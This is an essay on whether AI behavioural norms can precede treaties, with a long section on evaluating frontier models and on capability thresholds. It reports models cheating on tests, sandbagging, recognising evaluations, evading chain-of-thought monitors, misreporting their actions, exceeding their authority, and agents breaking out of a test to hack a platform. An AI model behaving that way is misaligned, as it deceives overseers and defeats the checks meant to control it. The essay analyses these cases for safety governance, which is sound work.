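# Norms for AI Before Treaties: Systems That Cannot Be Evaluated, Dangerous Capabilities, Lethal Decisions and Impersonation

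## What a behavioural norm is and why it may come before a treaty

A behavioural norm for artificial intelligence (AI) is a shared expectation about what governments and companies may do with AI systems. It works through political and social pressure, whether or not it is also law. No worldwide treaty yet limits what AI developers may build or release, and four norms are candidates for use until one does. Under these norms, developers should not deploy a system that nobody can meaningfully evaluate, which means test well enough to support a claim about how it will behave in use. They should not release a biological or cyber capability without control over its use. Armed forces should ensure that a person is accountable for every lethal decision. Nobody should let a machine pass as a person.

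Each of these norms has its own backers. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of a series of meetings between leading AI scientists, makes developers responsible for showing that their systems will stay within set limits. Participants at the Athens Roundtable, a policy meeting, listed cyber-offensive capabilities and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats among the areas that need prohibitions, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026). The United Nations, the Red Cross and the Pope have all asked for binding rules on lethal decisions, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), a public-radio report from Geneva. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, includes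 a ban on impersonation. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign for an agreement between governments by the end of 2026, covers nearly all of these areas.

### Norm, soft law, red line, custom, treaty

Autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a human operator stepping in, show how these terms differ.

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) define a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". A norm differs from other rules in its "oughtness", meaning that people disapprove when someone breaks it. They take a general form for norms from James Fearon, "good people do (or do not do) X in situations A, B, C". For weapons, the norm would be that responsible armies do not let a machine decide alone to kill. A norm can exist while some states ignore it, and the evidence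 for it is that those states make excuses. In the 1990s the United States kept explaining why it needed landmines in South Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that it would not have had to do so without an emerging norm against mines.

Soft law is a written expectation that is not legally binding. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, include codes of conduct, principles, standards and guidelines in this category. One example is the guiding principles that states agreed on in 2019 during talks on autonomous weapons. According to Blanchard's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, these principles affirm that the law of armed conflict still applies and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons.

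A red line prohibits something without weighing its benefits against its harms. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned that letting fully autonomous weapons kill would cross "a moral red line". The term does not imply any particular legal force, so a red line can appear in a speech, a company policy or a treaty.

Customary law binds states even if they have not signed a treaty. It arises when states generally follow a practice and do so because they believe the law requires it. No customary rule forbids autonomous weapons as such; according to Blanchard, states have yet to agree fully on how to define them. But older rules apply to them. Just Security's *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty* notes that the International Court of Justice applied the law of war to all weapons, whatever the technology. An army that uses an autonomous weapon must therefore spare soldiers who are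 surrendering.

A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that consent to it. At the UN conference on conventional weapons in November 2026, at least 50 countries wanted a strict timetable for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Russia, Israel and the United States signalled opposition, and the United States proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines instead. Overton (2026), in *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare*, counted thirteen years of UN talks without agreement on binding rules.

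### How a norm takes hold

Finnemore and Sikkink describe a norm "life cycle" with three stages, emergence, cascade and internalisation, each with its own motives and mechanisms. In the emergence stage, "norm entrepreneurs", people or groups who want a new standard, try to win governments over. Domestic politics matters most at this stage. Women's suffrage, for example, began as a demand inside a handful of countries. Once a critical mass of states accepts the standard, the norm reaches a tipping point and cascades as other states imitate them. In the internalisation stage, people take the norm so much for granted that compliance draws no comment.

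In this life cycle, the norm against autonomous killing has emerged but has not reached the tipping point. The count of 50 supporters overstates its strength, because the resistance comes from states that already develop and use semi-autonomous weapons. A norm held mainly by those with nothing to give up restrains very little. The life cycle may also fit AI less well because Finnemore and Sikkink wrote about standards for states, while companies usually decide whether to release an AI model, and they answer to investors and customers as well as to their peers. The life cycle is a reasonable guide to how AI norms may spread, but not to how quickly.

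### The five parts of a usable norm

Fearon's formula specifies whom a norm binds ("good people"), what triggers it ("situations A, B, C") and what conduct it forbids ("X"). Before anyone can rely on a norm, it must also specify what would prove compliance and what happens after a breach.

Reif's *AI Needs a Ten Commandments* proposes a list of prohibitions short enough for anyone to remember, such as "Do not deceive". That wording leaves out who must comply, how compliance is checked and what happens after a violation. A precise rule might bar a company that offers a conversational AI system to the public from letting the system claim to be human when a user sincerely asks. An independent tester would put the question to the live system every month and publish the answers, and a company whose system failed would take it offline until it passed.

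| Part | "Do not deceive" | The precise rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Developer, deployer, user or the software itself | The company that offers the system |
| What triggers it | Any situation, fiction and games included | A sincere question from a user |
| What it forbids | Any false impression | A claim to be human |
| What proves compliance | Nothing stated | Monthly published tests by an outsider |
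| What follows a breach | Nothing stated | Withdrawal until the system passes |

If a rule doesn't say who it binds, the developer and the business that deployed the model can blame each other. If it doesn't say when it applies, it also covers a chatbot playing a character in a story, and every company then writes its own exceptions. The rule also needs to define the forbidden conduct clearly. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* recommends marking out what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely not, then narrowing the grey area between them case by case. The post contrasts "power-seeking", which could describe any persuasive answer, with "self-replication", which involves actions that a tester can identify. Without proof of compliance, outsiders can't tell a careful company from a careless one. If breaking the rule has no consequences, following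 it may cost more than breaking it.

The precise rule does not cover a system whose users do not think to ask, whereas Reif's three words do. Reif is also right that plain prohibitions let ordinary people recognise a breach. Plain wording works while a norm is still gaining supporters, but it is not enough once a company has to show that it complied.

Most existing rules do not specify who would detect a breach. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers laws, bills, guidance and strategies from places that host no developer of frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time). Of the 127 prohibitions it identifies, 56 percent do not address detection. Among those that do, over half rely on the regulated party to monitor itself, and only 14 percent identify an outside monitor.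 Absolute bans, which are the most similar to red lines, lack a means of detection more often than conditional ones do, with 27 of 39 providing none.

The study applies a similar test to duties to report serious incidents. Such a duty needs an addressee, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence, and nobody can enforce it if any of these is missing. Of 27 operative reporting provisions, three state both a deadline and a consequence.

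### Norms on what a model can do and norms on how people use it

A norm can apply to an AI system's behaviour or to how people use the system. For impersonation, a norm on use prohibits people from directing a system to imitate someone, even if it is able to. A norm on behaviour requires developers to build a system that never claims to be human, even when instructed to. The post on the OECD website gives both wordings. The choice between them determines who must act and when. A developer can test a system before release, but an authority can enforce a ban on use only after someone has misused the system.

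Schwab and colleagues sort prohibitions more finely. Capability prohibitions target what a system can do, and enforcing them requires testing in advance. Use prohibitions target an application and require policing of conduct. Outcome prohibitions target a harmful result, whatever its cause, and require incident reporting and liability. A norm can also apply to systems with a certain capability without forbidding the capability itself. For example, the norm on biological and cyber capabilities lets a developer build a capable model but restricts how the developer releases it.

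The middle-power jurisdictions, among them the European Union, Brazil, India, Japan and the United Kingdom, mostly prohibit uses of AI. Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 address a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the use prohibitions are in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities, and none of the 127 sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect. Schwab and colleagues attribute the pattern to legal habit, because prohibitions are concentrated in areas where existing criminal or online-safety law could be used to impose them.

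Three of the four candidate norms have little national practice to copy. The study found one prohibition on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear uplift (the help that a model adds to what a person could already do), none on offensive cyber capability, and one provision on human impersonation, in a guideline from the United Arab Emirates. It found 136 provisions on evaluation, but only six are in binding law and 90 rely on self-assessment. The wording also differs between jurisdictions. For example, four approaches to loss of control over AI have no threshold or trigger in common. Emirati ethics texts forbid systems to hurt or deceive humans autonomously, the Australian state of New South Wales relies on kill switches and limits on self-replication, India on human approval of critical actions, and the EU's code of practice on a duty not to proceed.

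The study is a working paper, and it leaves out the United States, China, company commitments and everything military. It therefore provides no evidence about the norm on lethal decisions, or about practice in the two countries where developers build most of the strongest models.

### The case for norms first

The obvious argument for agreeing on norms before a treaty is speed. Wallach and colleagues set out five components for the international governance of AI and judged that only one, a body with limited enforcement powers, needs a treaty. Just Security adds that technology may outpace a treaty, and that states seeking consensus may weaken standards that already apply. But agreeing on a text quickly does not guarantee that restraint will follow quickly. States settled their principles on autonomous weapons in 2019 and were still arguing over the basics in 2026.

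Norms also spare governments the fight over ratification, which in many countries requires the legislature's approval. The United States never ratified the Ottawa Convention on landmines, but WGCU reports that the country gradually stopped deploying them and reduced its stockpiles. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) treats this accord as a model to build on. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the two sides negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, and neither made its restraint depend on the other's. A sceptic can fairly answer that states make such commitments when they would have held back anyway.

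Companies can adopt a norm even though they cannot ratify a treaty. At the Seoul AI summit, for example, twenty technology organisations signed voluntary safety commitments. Signing takes little effort, however, and Pasqua warns in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* that companies left to apply principles on their own may put their reputation before substance.

The argument from learning seems the best of the four. Nobody yet knows where many thresholds should be set. Even *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, written by campaigners to show what a binding agreement could look like, describes many of its numbers as guesses. A code can change when a guess proves wrong, which is why Pasqua calls soft law a "living laboratory". But learning from a code requires records, and rules that assign nobody to detect breaches will not produce them.

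### The case against, and the replies

Critics object that a norm creates no obligation, so states and companies can ignore it when it conflicts with their financial or political interests, and nobody can take them to court. Between states, norms and treaties differ less than this objection suggests, because international law has few means of enforcement of its own, as Just Security concedes. A treaty does, however, give other states recognised legal grounds to respond to a breach.

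Norms are also easy to abandon. A government or company can drop one with or without an announcement. States can leave treaties as well, and anyone who abandons an established norm is expected to justify it publicly, as the United States was for its position on landmines in Korea. But before a norm has spread, hardly anyone will ask for a justification.

More worryingly, a norm may replace law and reduce the pressure for it. Some people want this. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, favours voluntary norms and urges negotiators never to accept binding commitments, a position close to Washington's wider opposition to global regulation of AI. Allen and West argued in *It is time to negotiate global treaties on artificial intelligence* that states will find agreement much easier before they have fully deployed the technology. If they are right, states that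 spend years on guidelines may miss the best time to agree a treaty.

Defenders of norms reply that soft law often becomes hard law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not binding when it was adopted, and Pasqua traces requirements in the EU's AI Act to ethics guidelines from 2019. However, the EU had a legislature that could pass binding rules, while the UN weapons talks run by consensus, so one state can block an agreement.

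The objection is therefore stronger where a treaty is within reach. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons as disconnected from reality. If he is right, a norm there would not displace a treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons may be more attainable, since at least 50 governments want binding rules, and supporters of a landmine ban once left a stalled UN process to write the Ottawa Convention on their own. Five years spent drafting guidelines could prevent a treaty that those governments might otherwise get.

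## Not deploying systems that cannot be evaluated

The norm on evaluation forbids developers from deploying a system that nobody can meaningfully evaluate. It depends on what evaluators can find out, whereas most restrictions on technology depend on what a product does. It therefore bars even a harmless model if the model's tests are poor. If good tests reveal that a model is dangerous, the model can still satisfy this norm, and other rules must then decide what happens.

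Governments already often ask for evaluations, but most of the provisions Schwab and colleagues found rely on self-assessment. These provisions protect people only if the assessments can support the conclusions developers draw from them.

*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) borrows two standards from the social sciences for judging an evaluation. A measure is valid if it captures what the evaluator wants to know, and reliable if it gives consistent results. Suppose a company asks a model a thousand harmful questions and counts the refusals. The test is reliable if a second run gives about the same count, but it is valid only if people who want to misuse the model would approach it in the same way.

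OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that it gets harder to find out exactly what models can do as they become more capable, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety*. Evidence from 2026 points to four reasons for this.

### Tests that are too easy or too short

A test stops measuring ability once a model can do nearly everything in it. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reached this limit in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives a model software tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do them. It estimates the model's 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A good estimate requires many tasks around and above that length.

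METR also detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts an attempt to raise a score as cheating if it exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy the task rules out. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
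|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The resulting range for Sol's time horizon runs from under two working days to more than five working years. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Its earlier evaluation of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was much more precise, with an estimated horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is less than five times the bottom, compared with almost 900 times for Sol with the cheating attempts discarded.

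How to score cheating depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An employer who wants to know whether the model will do honest work should count it as failure. Someone who worries about what the model could do to a badly secured computer has reason to count some of it as success, because finding the fault took skill. METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not fully automate AI research. That judgement is sensible, but METR based it on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, rather than on the test it had set out to run.

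A test conversation can also be too short. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued in a paper of 13 November 2026 that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real use, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model may respond properly at first and then give harmful information after the user gradually changes the context.

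### Abilities that the tests do not draw out

A high score proves that a model has an ability, but a low score can mean either that the model lacks it or that the evaluator failed to bring it out. Poor instructions, missing tools and safeguards that block an answer all push scores down. For this reason, OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of Sol, access to its raw reasoning and a guide to setting up the company's own agent software. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that leading companies' safety policies call for evaluations that elicit a model's full capabilities. Evaluators can try to do this but cannot confirm that they have succeeded, so confidence in a low score depends on how thoroughly they tried.

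The problem gets worse if a model strategically underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that OpenAI found examples in its tests of GPT-6 Astra. According to the software vendor MindStudio, OpenAI concedes in its system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, that evaluators would probably not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

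GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, may be a system that cannot be evaluated. It scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's high-level biological tests, but an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suspects that the model recognised OpenAI's tests and held back. Sequitur ran its own evaluation, so a difference between the tests could also explain the gap. While both explanations remain possible, the lower scores are weak evidence that the model is less capable.

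### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, published by Transformer in September 2025, reports that Anthropic's model called out its evaluators or refused to answer about 13 percent of the time. Anthropic then searched the model's internal activity for patterns linked to fake or suspicious content and suppressed them. Sonnet mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, but it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Recognising tests therefore explained part of its good results, but not all of its improvement.

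That experiment changed the model's recognition of tests and measured the effect on its conduct, whereas most other evidence shows only that the two occur together. For *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained two models to reason about a rule against scheming before they acted. The rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the task, fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini. OpenAI warned that better recognition of tests may have distorted the result, so the training may have made the models more honest or better at noticing when they were being tested.

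By September 2026, Apollo Research had found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1 percent of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. The difference between this figure and the earlier 13 percent does not establish a trend, because the models, tests and testers all differed. OpenAI listed evaluation awareness in Astra's system card as a limit on what its alignment tests show, and it reported more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. According to Sharma, in *AI Security and Guardrails Take Focus at AI Safety Connect*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 also warned that a model may perform safely under controlled evaluation and behave differently once people use it.

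### Written reasoning as a guide

Evaluators can partly address sandbagging and test recognition by reading the chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. If the text mentions a test or a plan to hide a mistake, the evaluator learns something the final answer would not have revealed.

This remedy is weakening. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor could less reliably detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions. OpenAI also tested whether models could change their written reasoning when told to. For reasoning of moderate length, Astra did so in 60.9 percent of cases, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol and 1.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking, Financial Express reported. Reasoning that a model can rewrite at will is poor evidence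 of how it reached its answer. OpenAI also found that Astra and its successor could evade monitoring of their reasoning in some tests.

In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, however, Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misalignment as Sol. Forkast reports that monitors that looked only at the model's actions did better on Astra than on Sol. Anyone who trusts these results can argue that evaluators should stop relying on written reasoning and watch actions instead.

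METR had already said, in its June evaluation of Sol, that it could become more concerned if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and METR took some comfort from this because it showed that OpenAI's monitoring could catch such behaviour. Standard testing before deployment cannot show whether a model has learned to avoid detection, because it does not give evaluators deep access to the developer's internal systems.

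### How much a clean record proves

Even perfect tests can only rule out failures that are common enough to show up in them. Suppose that a model fails on each trial with probability p, and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small p gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

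After 3,000 trials without a failure, an evaluator can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent. To show that it is below 1 in 100,000, the evaluator needs about 300,000 clean trials. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so the evaluator would need roughly 470,000. Even 1 in 100,000 is not a strict standard for a popular product, because a system that carried out a million tasks a day at that rate would fail ten times a day.

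Not all of the 54,000 tasks in OpenAI's simulation passed without a warning. If they had, the simulation would have put the failure rate below about 1 in 18,000.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand rewordings of ten scenarios contain much less information than 3,000 separate scenarios. The result is weaker still if the model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, because then only the trials it did not recognise as tests are evidence of how it will behave with real users.

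| Clean trials | Share the model recognised | Trials that still count | 95% upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | None | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | 41.1% | 1,767 | 0.17% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 150 | 2% |
| 300,000 | None | 300,000 | 0.001% |
| 300,000 | 95% | 15,000 | 0.02% |

At the rate of test recognition that Apollo found in Astra, the bound weakens only modestly. At a hypothetical 95 percent, higher than anyone has measured, the bound would be twenty times weaker, and an evaluator would need six million clean trials to get back to 1 in 100,000. But the observed rate may be too low, since evaluators can miss recognition that leaves no trace in the text, and thezvi describes Astra as sometimes silently aware of tests.

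Throwing out every trial that the model recognised as a test is the cautious choice. If recognition made no difference to behaviour, all 3,000 trials would count and the bound would stay at 0.1 percent. Anthropic's experiment on Sonnet suggests that recognition matters in some cases and not in others, so the recognised trials provide some evidence, but nobody can yet quantify how much. The 150 remaining trials may also make the model look safer than it is, because they may be ones in which it had nothing to gain by misbehaving.

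### Safety cases and the burden of proof

Because testing always leaves some doubt, a norm has to settle who bears the burden of that doubt. Most company policies are conditional promises of the kind described in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay the model if they are not. For example, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company must make sure that consumers can't easily obtain that help. The duty begins only once someone has established that the model has the capability, so the wording lets the company go ahead if the test is inconclusive. A careful company may treat an inconclusive result as if the model had the capability, but the promise doesn't require it to.

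A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers should likewise be able to explain why they think their systems pose no unacceptable risk. Under this approach, an inconclusive test counts against deployment because it leaves a gap in the developer's argument.

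A safety case starts from a claim about a particular use, such as "this model can work on our own code, without internet access, and will not cause serious damage". It divides the claim into smaller claims, attaches evidence to each, and states the assumptions and the risk that remains. Apollo Research's work at OpenAI, which began in November 2026, has this shape. Apollo is to assess four claims about whether OpenAI's models would work covertly against their developers, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out:

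- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not elicit it.
- The models have not attempted it in internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Laying the argument out this way shows where it is weak. The claim about strong tests depends on models not recognising them. The claim about detectable reasoning depends on written reasoning, which became less reliable with Astra. If that claim fails, a reader can see that the argument depends more on the other three, which a single verdict of "safe" would hide.

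On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed applying the idea before deployment. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI had already held back its largest planned run in August while it gathered more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company did not claim that its documents were full safety cases yet. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that AI developers would struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

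The technical part of the guidelines covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several of the measures. Developers should track whether models recognise tests and set levels of recognition above which work cannot proceed. They should keep automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to disguise it. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do and set up alerts that automatically pause a run. The guidelines add organisational steps, including written dissents, a statement of residual risk, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

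A developer that followed every item in the guidelines would not have shown that its training run was safe, because it could still have overlooked the failure that happens. Engineers in older industries can assess safety more reliably because they know most of the ways their machines break. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point to the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which split a nuclear accident into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. Nobody can draw up an equivalent list of failures for general-purpose AI in advance, because it works in open-ended settings.

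thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reaches a similar verdict: full adoption would be far better than current practice, but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. That seems right, since blocked attempts are among the few pieces of evidence about a model's tendencies that do not depend on waiting for harm.

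### A failed test and a missing one

OpenAI published its proposal in the same week that it abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In an interview that thezvi quotes, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It was more deceptive, not always telling users truthfully what it had or had not done. It also exceeded its authority, pushing ahead without asking permission and sometimes turning to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI kept the underlying base model for further training. In November it released a later model, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as OpenAI's new frontier system.

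This was an act of restraint, but it does not show that OpenAI follows the norm against deploying systems that cannot be evaluated. Its tests worked, and the company acted on the bad result. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, and people in many industries would agree that a firm should not sell a product that has failed its checks.

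GPT-5.6 Sol is closer to the kind of case the norm addresses, because METR could not measure its abilities robustly and OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra, although it showed more awareness of tests than GPT-6 Astra had. In 2026, OpenAI withheld a model whose results were bad but released models whose results had become harder to interpret, adding safeguards and monitoring. The company can fairly reply that Sol was tested and that the doubt concerned one important measurement among several. In Sol's system card, OpenAI treated the model as highly capable in the biological and cyber fields and applied safeguards to match, and METR saw no sign of a leap in ability.

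The contrast still reveals a bad incentive, because a company with weak tests can miss faults and ship on time, while a company that tests well finds them and loses a release. A norm that treats an uninformative test like a failed one would remove the advantage of weak testing.

### Objections

The norm is easier to defend if it requires a claim about a stated use than if it requires knowledge of everything a model might do. No general-purpose model can be fully evaluated, so critics can rightly say that the stricter version would ban either all of them or none. A model that answers questions about train times, with no tools or internet access, requires a much narrower claim than an agent that runs a company's computers. A developer can also widen access in stages and learn from each. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes such a sequence, with a safety review before a model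 moves from sandboxed research to staff use and another before it reaches customers. Models may behave differently when they recognize a test, but this cannot distort evidence from real use. A company could write a narrow claim and then sell the model for everything, so the claim has to cover every use the company permits.

Cost is a harder problem, because a large laboratory can afford 300,000 trials more easily than a start-up can. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the monitored models' computing use. A rule that makes developers prove safety therefore favours those who already have the money and staff to do it. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) argues on OpenAI's behalf that frontier safety duties should fall only on a handful of well-resourced laboratories. This works as long as only rich laboratories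 build frontier models. But Lehane expects models from around the world, including open ones, to come increasingly close to today's frontier, and an exemption based on a developer's size would then miss some systems that the norm should cover. A threshold based on capability would avoid this gap, but some small developers would face the full cost. Shared test suites could lower that cost, but models might learn to recognise them.

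The strongest objection to the usual wording is that it leaves out use inside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a secure test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A rule about public release would not have applied, because the harm came from a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month later, acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capabilities.

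OpenAI's own documents covered this stage unevenly. The *Preparedness Framework* restricts deployment once a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability, but requires safeguards during development only at the higher "Critical" level. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has deployed externally and "in some cases" internally. The September guidelines on safety cases cover reinforcement learning but neither kind of deployment. According to Lehane, OpenAI added a compulsory alignment evaluation for Astra before wider internal use. By November, the company described reviews at every stage.

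Extending the norm to a developer's internal use of models creates a problem. Developers cannot evaluate a model without running it, so a flat ban on running unevaluated models would prevent the evaluation. The norm can instead limit what a model can access. A new model would start in a sealed environment, and the developer could widen its access only as far as the test evidence supported, whether the users were customers or employees.

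### What "meaningfully evaluated" could mean

Existing texts word this norm in several ways, which differ mainly in what happens when a test is inconclusive. A late version came around the start of December 2026, when Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies should prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability. For the first level, the proof would focus on whether people can monitor the model. This is close to the norm on evaluation, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal leaves open where the level lies and how a company would pass.

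The proposal also has a measurement problem. OpenAI wants to set the levels partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki concedes that laboratories can hardly compare their scores and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from the company's internal code.

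GPT-5.6 Sol makes a useful trial for each wording, since its main capability test gave no robust answer.

| Wording | Would it have held back GPT-5.6 Sol? |
|---|---|
| No deployment at High capability until the risks are "sufficiently minimized" (*Preparedness Framework*) | No. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient |
| Slow or stop systems that the company "cannot sufficiently safeguard" (Lehane) | No, for the same reason |
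| Run evaluations designed to elicit full capabilities (company policies) | No. The wording covers the design of a test and not its result |
| Use "state of the art" methods (the EU's code of practice) | Probably not. The best available method can still fail |
| Explain why the system is safe enough (*Safety cases for frontier AI*) | Possibly. It depends on who judges the explanation |
| Prove adequate safeguards at each capability level (Altman and Brockman) | Unknown. Nobody has set the levels |

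Another weakness of the phrase "state of the art", according to Jackson and colleagues, is that the EU's code does not define it and experts have not agreed on what it is. If every method in the field is poor, a developer can comply by using a poor method. Words such as "sufficiently" leave the decision to the company that wants to release the model.

A stricter wording would make deployment depend on the result of the evaluation. Developers could not give a frontier model to customers, or to staff outside a sealed environment, until they had published a claim about the model's behaviour in that use and the highest failure rate consistent with their tests. They would count only trials in which the model showed no sign of recognising a test, and an outside evaluator would confirm the figures. If the evaluators could not narrow the result to a range agreed beforehand, the developer could not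 deploy the model. An estimate of between 13 and 11,400 hours, for example, would be too wide under any reasonable limit.

This wording would reward a developer for training a model not to mention tests, since every trial in which the model didn't mention being tested would count in the developer's favour. The published failure bound would improve while the evidence behind it got worse. The rule would therefore also have to forbid training against the chain of thought. METR praised OpenAI for not doing this with Sol, but an outsider could confirm it only by inspecting the training.

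## Deciding when a biological or cyber capability is dangerous

Even an informative test only produces a score, so someone has to decide which scores are too dangerous for an ordinary release. Developers do this by setting capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which their conditional promises take effect. The norm on biological and cyber capabilities is weak without thresholds, because a developer will not control a capability it has not recognised as dangerous.

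### From a threat to a pass mark

A threshold starts with a threat scenario, which describes who might cause harm and how a model could help them. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI limits these scenarios to harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nobody can safely stage such an event, so evaluators choose a substitute test and a cutoff score that marks the threshold. They also need a margin for error, since both the test and the cutoff are imprecise.

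OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) works through a scenario in which a person with basic technical training uses a model to make a known biological weapon. Such a person lacks hands-on experience, so one of the stand-in tests covers troubleshooting failed laboratory experiments. OpenAI gave the test to 12 experts with doctorates and set the pass mark at their 80th percentile, 36.4 percent. Astra scored 48.44 percent, or 63.46 percent after adjusting for questions it refused to answer.

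The margin for error depends on whether the test's 156 questions are independent. If they are, the 95 percent interval around Astra's unadjusted score runs from about 41 to 56 percent, entirely above the mark. But the questions come in sets of three, each about a single laboratory procedure. If a model tends to get all three right or all three wrong, the test has closer to 52 independent items, and the interval widens to between 35 and 62 percent, which includes the mark. The mark is also uncertain, because the 80th percentile of 12 people is roughly the third-best score. Astra's adjusted score is high enough that these uncertainties don't change the verdict, but they could for a model that scored 40 percent.

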